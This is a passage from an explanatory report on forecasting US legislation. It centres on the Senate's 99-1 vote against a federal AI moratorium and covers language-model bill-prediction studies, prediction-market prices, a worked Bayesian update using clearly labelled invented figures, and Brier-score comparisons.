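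Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have not made the problem easy. Le and colleagues tested them on 99 bills from Congress and other legislatures, of which 38 were adopted and 61 failed. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on adopted and failed bills, so guessing scores 0.50. Models given only the text scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. Adding dated events from before the decision raised the models' score to 0.89, and the whole gain came from the 36 per cent of bills with such events on record.

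A version with several cooperating models reached 0.96, but 64 per cent of the bills predated those models' training, so the training data may have included some of the results. Many of the earlier events also came from analyses published after the bill's date. Le and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 or before. Newer models may forecast better, but they will be harder to test on past bills because their training data will include more about how those bills ended.

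Votes like the one in July 2025 are especially hard for this kind of test. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' hypothetical votes with legislators' real ones on 1,221 floor votes. It left out procedural votes because giving a model enough context to vote consistently on them is difficult. A vote on an amendment during a vote-a-rama needs the same sort of context.

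### Whether the size of a majority helps

Nay's model had no information about vote tallies. The closest thing it had was the number of cosponsors, and bills with more cosponsors were more likely to become law. Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026), in *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, similarly found that in both chambers, bills from 1973 to 2025 with more cosponsors were more likely to pass the chamber where they were introduced.

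Pereira and colleagues don't claim that cosponsors cause bills to pass, and their other results suggest other explanations. Bills with many cosponsors tend to be introduced early in a Congress, so they have more time to pass. More of them are also resolutions, some of which only express an opinion. Popular bills attract both cosponsors and votes. Even if the link is causal, it may not apply to lopsided votes, because members usually sign a bill long before they know whether it will pass.

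Splitting a forecast into stages makes it easier to see what a large majority could add. The forecasting site 535.fyi, as 535.fyi's *Track record* (2026) explains, multiplies three probabilities:

P(law) = P(reaches a floor vote) × P(passes if voted on) × P(survives the other chamber and the president).

In June 2026 the site applied this to a bill promoting exports of American AI technology, which a House committee had approved by 37 to 7. 535.fyi's *H.R. 6996 — Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026) gives the bill a 7 per cent chance of reaching the floor, a 99 per cent chance of passing if it did and a 17 per cent chance of surviving after that, for a combined chance of about 1 per cent.

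Suppose the House then passed the bill by 420 to 5. The first two probabilities would become 1, and the forecast would rise to 17 per cent. A vote of 230 to 200 would have the same effect. The extra 190 votes would raise the forecast further only if they were a sign that senators or the president were more likely to agree. The model already gave the House a high probability of passing the bill.

Estimates for the later stages vary a lot among bills that have passed one chamber. The site gave a House-passed bill on federal contracting a 52 per cent chance in *H.R. 5235 — Skills-Based Federal Contracting Act of 2025*. It gave a House-passed bill on a time capsule for the country's 250th anniversary 33 per cent in *H.R. 469 — Semiquincentennial Congressional Time Capsule Act*, even though the model rated that bill slightly more likely than the contracting bill to get 60 votes in the Senate.

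The site's models are much better at predicting members' votes than at predicting which bills become law. In tests on five past Congresses, their forecasts of individual votes had Brier scores 66 to 76 per cent lower than those of forecasts from base rates alone. For enactment, the scores were only 9 to 13 per cent lower. When the site published these figures in June 2026, none of its live forecasts had been tested.

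### Forecasts of federal preemption

Several forecasting sites ran questions on the moratorium in the summer of 2025. After the Senate vote, their forecasts were all close to zero:

- The crowd on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) put the chance that the Senate would pass a moratorium through reconciliation at 3 per cent.
- On the play-money market Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, with 100 traders, the price was 1 per cent.
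- The 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened the day before the vote, gave 0.1 per cent.

These numbers cannot show how much the size of the 99-vote majority affected the forecasts, because removing the clause from the bill by 54 votes to 46 would have pushed the forecasts to about the same level.

The changing text also made the questions hard to settle. The creator of the ten-year market had to revise its rules several times in June as the Senate rewrote the clause. A penalty of $500 million or less per state would not count as a moratorium, but one of $40 billion might. Traders were betting partly on the Senate and partly on how the creator would interpret the result. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one trader argued that people betting on "yes" had overlooked the Byrd rule.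 The trader won the bet, but not because of the Byrd rule, since the parliamentarian later accepted the rewritten clause.

A broader question, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, better shows how forecasters saw preemption after the vote. It covers almost any federal law that overrides state AI laws, including a narrow one or one with federal rules attached. The market's probability was 38 per cent in late November 2025, while the defence-bill attempt that Lima-Strong (2025) reported was still under way, and 24 per cent by March 2026.

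In between, Republican leaders had given up on the defence bill and Trump had signed his executive order, which does not count as a law. The price may have fallen for those reasons, or because less time was left. The market was tiny, with six traders in November and 13 in March, so one new trader could have moved it. Five traders on another question, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, gave a 34 per cent chance in December to a nearly complete moratorium before 2030. These forecasts are weak, but they all still gave a moratorium some chance after the 99 to 1 vote.

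The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argued that a new moratorium would probably need substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance. While the defence bill was still under discussion, the institute also predicted that the attempt to use it would probably fail, and it did. State of AI, an annual review of the industry, predicted that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the ban unconstitutional. Trump issued an order in December, but it did not ban those laws, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

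### A worked update

Commentators described the same tally very differently. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls it "a clear rejection" of the moratorium. A week after the vote, the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat* (2025) described the proposal as "narrowly defeated", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote of its "near-enactment". Forecasters usually give each possibility a probability and update those probabilities based on the vote, so they don't have to choose one description.

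Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that a federal law overriding most state AI laws will pass within 18 months. The forecaster considers three hypotheses about how the Senate would have split if every senator had voted as though the result depended on them. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the vote | Chance of a near-unanimous recorded vote to strike | Product | Probability after the vote | Chance of a law within 18 months |
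|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad opposition to the moratorium | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Narrow opposition | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Narrow support | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The third column matters most. Under broad opposition, a near-unanimous vote is likely but not certain, since the Senate might have used a voice vote instead. Under narrow opposition, leaders who know they will lose may let everyone join the winners, or the vote may go 54 to 46 against them. Under narrow support, leaders have the votes to keep the clause and little reason to give it up.

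Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The forecaster multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the vote under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of the products, which is 0.247. Before the vote, the chance of a law was

0.15 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.164.

Afterwards it is

0.36 × 0.01 + 0.61 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 0.35 = 0.062.

The forecast falls from about 16 per cent to about 6 per cent. It would fall to 1 per cent only if the forecaster became certain of broad opposition. The vote makes broad opposition more likely, but still less likely than narrow opposition. The whole fall comes from the third hypothesis, which the vote almost rules out.

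A narrow defeat would have caused most of the same drop in the forecast. Suppose the chance of a recorded vote of about 54 to 46 to strike the clause was 0.05 under broad opposition, 0.60 under narrow opposition and 0.05 under narrow support. After that vote, the forecast would have been about 9 per cent. On these figures, a narrow defeat lowers the forecast by seven points, and a 99 to 1 defeat lowers it by another three.

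The answer depends on the inputs, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Forecast before the vote | Forecast after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 6% |
| Near-unanimous vote under narrow support: 0.10 instead of 0.02 | 16% | 9% |
| Near-unanimous vote under narrow opposition: 0.05 instead of 0.30 | 16% | 4% |
| Near-unanimous vote under narrow opposition: 0.60 instead of 0.30 | 16% | 7% |
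| Starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 | 11% | 4% |
| Chance of a law under narrow opposition: 0.20 instead of 0.08 | 22% | 14% |
| Chance of a law under narrow opposition: 0.02 instead of 0.08 | 13% | 3% |

Even under extreme assumptions, the forecast stays above 1 per cent. It would be about 2 per cent if a near-unanimous vote were 30 times as likely under broad opposition as under narrow opposition, and 600 times as likely as under narrow support.

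The chance of a law under narrow opposition has the largest effect on the final probability, and we can't estimate it from the tally. It depends on whether the losing side will try again, what it will offer and whether it can find 60 votes. Blackburn's statement that she wanted federal protections first was better evidence of that chance than the other 98 votes to strike. The chance also depends on what counts as a law. The 38 per cent on Manifold is not directly comparable with the 6 per cent here, because the market also counted narrow laws.

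### Why one outcome cannot settle the argument

The 18 months end on 1 January 2027. By early December 2026 no such law had passed. If none passes by then, the forecaster who said 6 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.06², or about 0.004, and one who said 1 per cent will have 0.0001.

The second score is better, but it is very weak evidence that 1 per cent was the right forecast. The 1 per cent forecaster gave a probability of 0.99 to no law passing and the other gave it 0.94, so the outcome favours the 1 per cent forecaster by a ratio of only 1.05. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the 1 per cent forecaster a 51 per cent chance of being right. If a law had passed, that would have favoured the other forecaster by six to one.

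Telling the two forecasters apart takes many similar cases. If one always forecast 6 per cent and the other 1 per cent, and no law ever followed, it would take 58 cases to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the 1 per cent forecaster. With a few laws among the cases, the average number needed would be about 50 if 6 per cent were right and about 90 if 1 per cent were right. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which several attempts to pass preemption in the same Congress are not. The 2013 budget session produced only four near-unanimous amendments, so collecting enough comparable votes would take many years.

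The difference still matters to anyone who has to act on the forecast. A company that would lose $100 million if Congress overrode state laws should be willing to spend up to $6 million to protect itself if the probability is 6%, but only up to $1 million if it is 1%.

### Questions to ask about a lopsided vote

Forecasters can estimate the numbers in an update like this by answering six questions, most of them from public records within a day or two.

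| Question | What the answer changes | Answer for the moratorium vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did members know the result beforehand? | If they did, a narrow majority can easily look like a near-unanimous one | Very probably, since the compromise had collapsed the evening before |
| What was the alternative? | A vote against one text is weak evidence about a different text | The same budget bill without the clause, not federal rules |
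| Did the losing side's leaders vote with the winners? | If they did, they had given up on the text, and perhaps only for that day | Yes, including Cruz and Thune |
| Was the vote binding? | A vote with no legal effect costs members little | Yes for that bill, but not for later bills or for the president |
| Who can still block the policy? | This sets the chance of a law after the vote | Any 41 senators, for an ordinary preemption bill |
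| What did earlier counts show? | These provide the starting probabilities | About 54 votes to strike, based on public statements |

Leaders' votes are the easiest to misread. Cruz still supported a moratorium five months after the vote (S&P Global, 2025), so a forecaster should not count his vote as a change of mind. If leaders vote with the winners and then drop the subject for a year, the evidence of broad opposition is much stronger.

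Whether a vote is binding also depends on whether other routes to the same goal remain open. The Senate's vote did not prevent the president's executive order, though that route has been slow. The Justice Department was the only agency to meet the order's 11 March 2026 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The questions can also distinguish between votes with nearly the same tally. The Take It Down Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act both passed the House almost unanimously, but only the second still needed Democratic votes in the Senate. A forecaster who asked who could still block each bill would have given them very different chances when the House voted.

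It is best to write down the chance of a near-unanimous vote under each hypothesis before the roll call. After a 99 to 1 vote, the result tends to look inevitable, and it is tempting to choose probabilities that make it so.
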